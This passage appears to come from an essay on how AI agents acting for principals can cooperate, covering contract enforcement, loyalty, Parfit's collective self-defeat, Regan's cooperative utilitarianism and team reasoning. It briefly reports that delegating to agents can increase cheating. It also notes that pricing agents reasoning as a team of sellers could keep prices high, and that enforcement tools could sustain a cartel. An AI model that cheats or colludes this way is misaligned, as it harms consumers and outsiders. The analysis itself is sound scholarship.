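Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, warns that the experiment compared particular versions of these arrangements and that other versions might rank differently. The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria, since rejecting a contract remains stable if every player expects the others to reject it. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that even willing cooperators can fail to cooperate if each aims for a version of cooperation that is slightly better for itself.

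These arrangements also need someone to run them. A platform that hosts trading agents could enforce contracts between them, but cars that meet for a few seconds at a junction may have no such platform. Sellers could also use the same tools to enforce a cartel. Where suitable enforcement exists and outsiders don't lose, changing the game is the better option, because no principal has to make a sacrifice that others can exploit. Elsewhere, designers still have to decide whether an agent may spend its principal's money on other people.

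### Loyalty to the principal

An employee who gave away the company's money to help its competitors would probably be fired, even if the competitors gained more than the company lost. An AI agent that does the same with its principal's money seems no better. The principal may have chosen the agent to protect its own interests, and may never learn where the money went.

Loyal agents may also do more good if they are the only kind people will use. A self-driving car that gives way to other drivers when that is worse for its passengers helps those drivers only if somebody buys it. Conitzer notes that self-driving cars may be more popular if they act on behalf of their owners.

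But loyalty shouldn't mean doing whatever benefits the principal. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that delegation can lead to more selfish behaviour and even cheating. A principal has no right to cheat, whether in person or through an agent.

Beyond not cheating, how generous an agent is at its principal's expense should depend mostly on what the principal has agreed to. An owner might allow a household agent to spend up to five dollars a month on contributions that bring others at least twice what they cost. The agent would then contribute at a multiplier of 3, where the others gain six times what the principal loses, but not at a multiplier of 0.5. A developer that sets such a policy itself should tell customers, because otherwise they pay for generosity they never agreed to.

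Consent doesn't solve the original problem, however, because each principal in a public goods game would prefer that the others consent. Traffic rules apply to drivers whether or not they agree to them. A law requiring all agents to contribute could likewise leave every principal better off, provided somebody enforced it.

### When everyone is loyal

Some moral theories give each person special duties to particular people, such as their own children. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1979) points out that everyone can follow such a theory successfully and make its intended beneficiaries worse off. For example, when all parents put their own children first, all the children can end up worse off. The theory then fails by its own standard, because it requires each parent to do what is best for their own children. Parfit calls this direct collective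 self-defeat.

The same thing can happen to loyal agents. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 3, five agents that each do what is best for their own principal leave every principal with nothing instead of 2.

Altruistic principals can have this problem too. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with 10,000 dollars left to give. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar and cleaning the other town at nothing. Each fund achieves 30,000 units of what it values if both spend on their own towns, but 40,000 if both give to climate work. Their loyalty to different towns therefore puts them in a prisoner's dilemma, which they could escape if each made its climate donation conditional on the other's.

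Parfit's argument supports making agreements between principals and designing agents that can carry them out. It doesn't show that a single agent should contribute when the others won't, because that agent's principal would get −0.4, which is worse by the standard of loyalty than getting nothing.

Some philosophers doubt that collective self-defeat is a good objection to a moral theory. Budolfson (2024) argues in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* that every interesting moral theory has this problem in some situations. If so, collective self-defeat can't be a sufficient reason to reject loyalty. But principals would still have a practical reason to want their agents to cooperate with each other, whatever moral theory they hold, because a payoff of 2 is better than nothing.

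A developer with many customers may face a different choice from any one of them. If at least two of the five players use copies of its agent, those customers do better when all the copies contribute than when all of them defect. But each customer could do better still by switching to a competitor's agent that defects, so the developer might struggle to keep them.

Copies could also reach this conclusion themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that philosophers disagree about whether to defect against a copy of oneself. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes, so it should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's. According to evidential decision theory, the agent should also treat its choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and therefore cooperate.

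The theory is hard to apply to existing language models, which aren't good at judging whether they are alike. Tewolde reports that they generally cooperate more when they are given a higher similarity score, but that it makes little difference whether the score reflects strategic behaviour or is arbitrary. The models also tend to overestimate their similarity to others.

### What should we do?

Agents that care equally about everyone can also fail collectively. In one version of the power cut, the electricity company sends a repair crew only if at least three of the five households call. If nobody else is calling, an agent that maximises the total given what the others do won't call either, because one call wouldn't bring the crew. Five such agents can therefore all stay silent.

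Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, traces this problem to two reasonable ideas about how to produce the best consequences. The first is that each individual should do whatever is best in the circumstances, and the second is that a group should do whatever is best for it to do together. A rule of doing one's part in the ideal plan satisfies the second idea if everyone follows it. But if only one household followed the rule, its call would be useless.

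Regan proposes that each agent proceed in two steps. It first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate. It then does its part in the best plan for that group, taking into account what everyone else is going to do. In the power cut, this would mean:

| Willing agents | Other households that will call anyway | What the willing agents do | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Neither calls | 0 |
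| 2 | 1 | Both call | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | All three call | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | Three of them call | 12 |

Regan's theory therefore has a property he calls adaptability. As *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains, the agents who satisfy an adaptable theory produce the best results they can as a group, however few they are and whatever everyone else does. Regan proved that no traditional theory is adaptable if it only prescribes outward actions. Agents also have to look for potential partners in the right way.

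Critics thought the idea might be circular, since my willingness to cooperate can depend on yours, and yours on mine. Regan argues that it isn't, but admits that showing this is difficult. He was mainly interested in theory and says relatively little about how people would apply the idea. Software agents might find it easier to apply, since they could register their willingness to cooperate on a shared platform or inspect each other's code.

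Regan's method differs from conditional cooperation. In the five-player game with a multiplier of 3, an agent that uses it to maximise everyone's total will contribute even if the other four defect, because their gains count too. The two approaches are more alike if the willing agents care only about their own principals. A lone contributor's principal would lose 0.4, so the agent should defect, but if two willing agents both contribute, each principal gains 0.2. A designer can therefore combine Regan's method with loyalty to principals, as long as each agent can trust its partners not to defect to gain another 0.4.

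The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a related idea called team reasoning. Each player asks "What should we do?" instead of standard game theory's "What should I do?", works out the best combination of actions for the team, and then does its part.

Suppose two delivery robots are trying to meet, and each must choose one of two meeting points. They get 2 each if both choose the better one, 1 each if both choose the worse one, and nothing if they choose differently. If a robot expects the other to go to the worse point, it does best to go there too. Giving it an altruism weight doesn't help, because their payoffs are already identical. Team reasoning leads both to the better point, since that is the best plan for the pair.

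In a prisoner's dilemma, team reasoning favours cooperation, but a partner who reasons individually will take advantage of it. Sugden thought that people have reason to do their part only if they are assured that others will do theirs, while Bacharach let the team's plan account for the chance that some members won't reason as a team. Sugden's version protects a principal better when an agent meets strangers. Bacharach's can achieve more when most strangers are likely to cooperate and a single failure does little harm.

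Neither version specifies who belongs to the team. In the five-player game, an agent will contribute if its team includes all the players, but defect if its team is only itself and its principal. Two pricing agents that reasoned as a team of sellers would keep their prices high.
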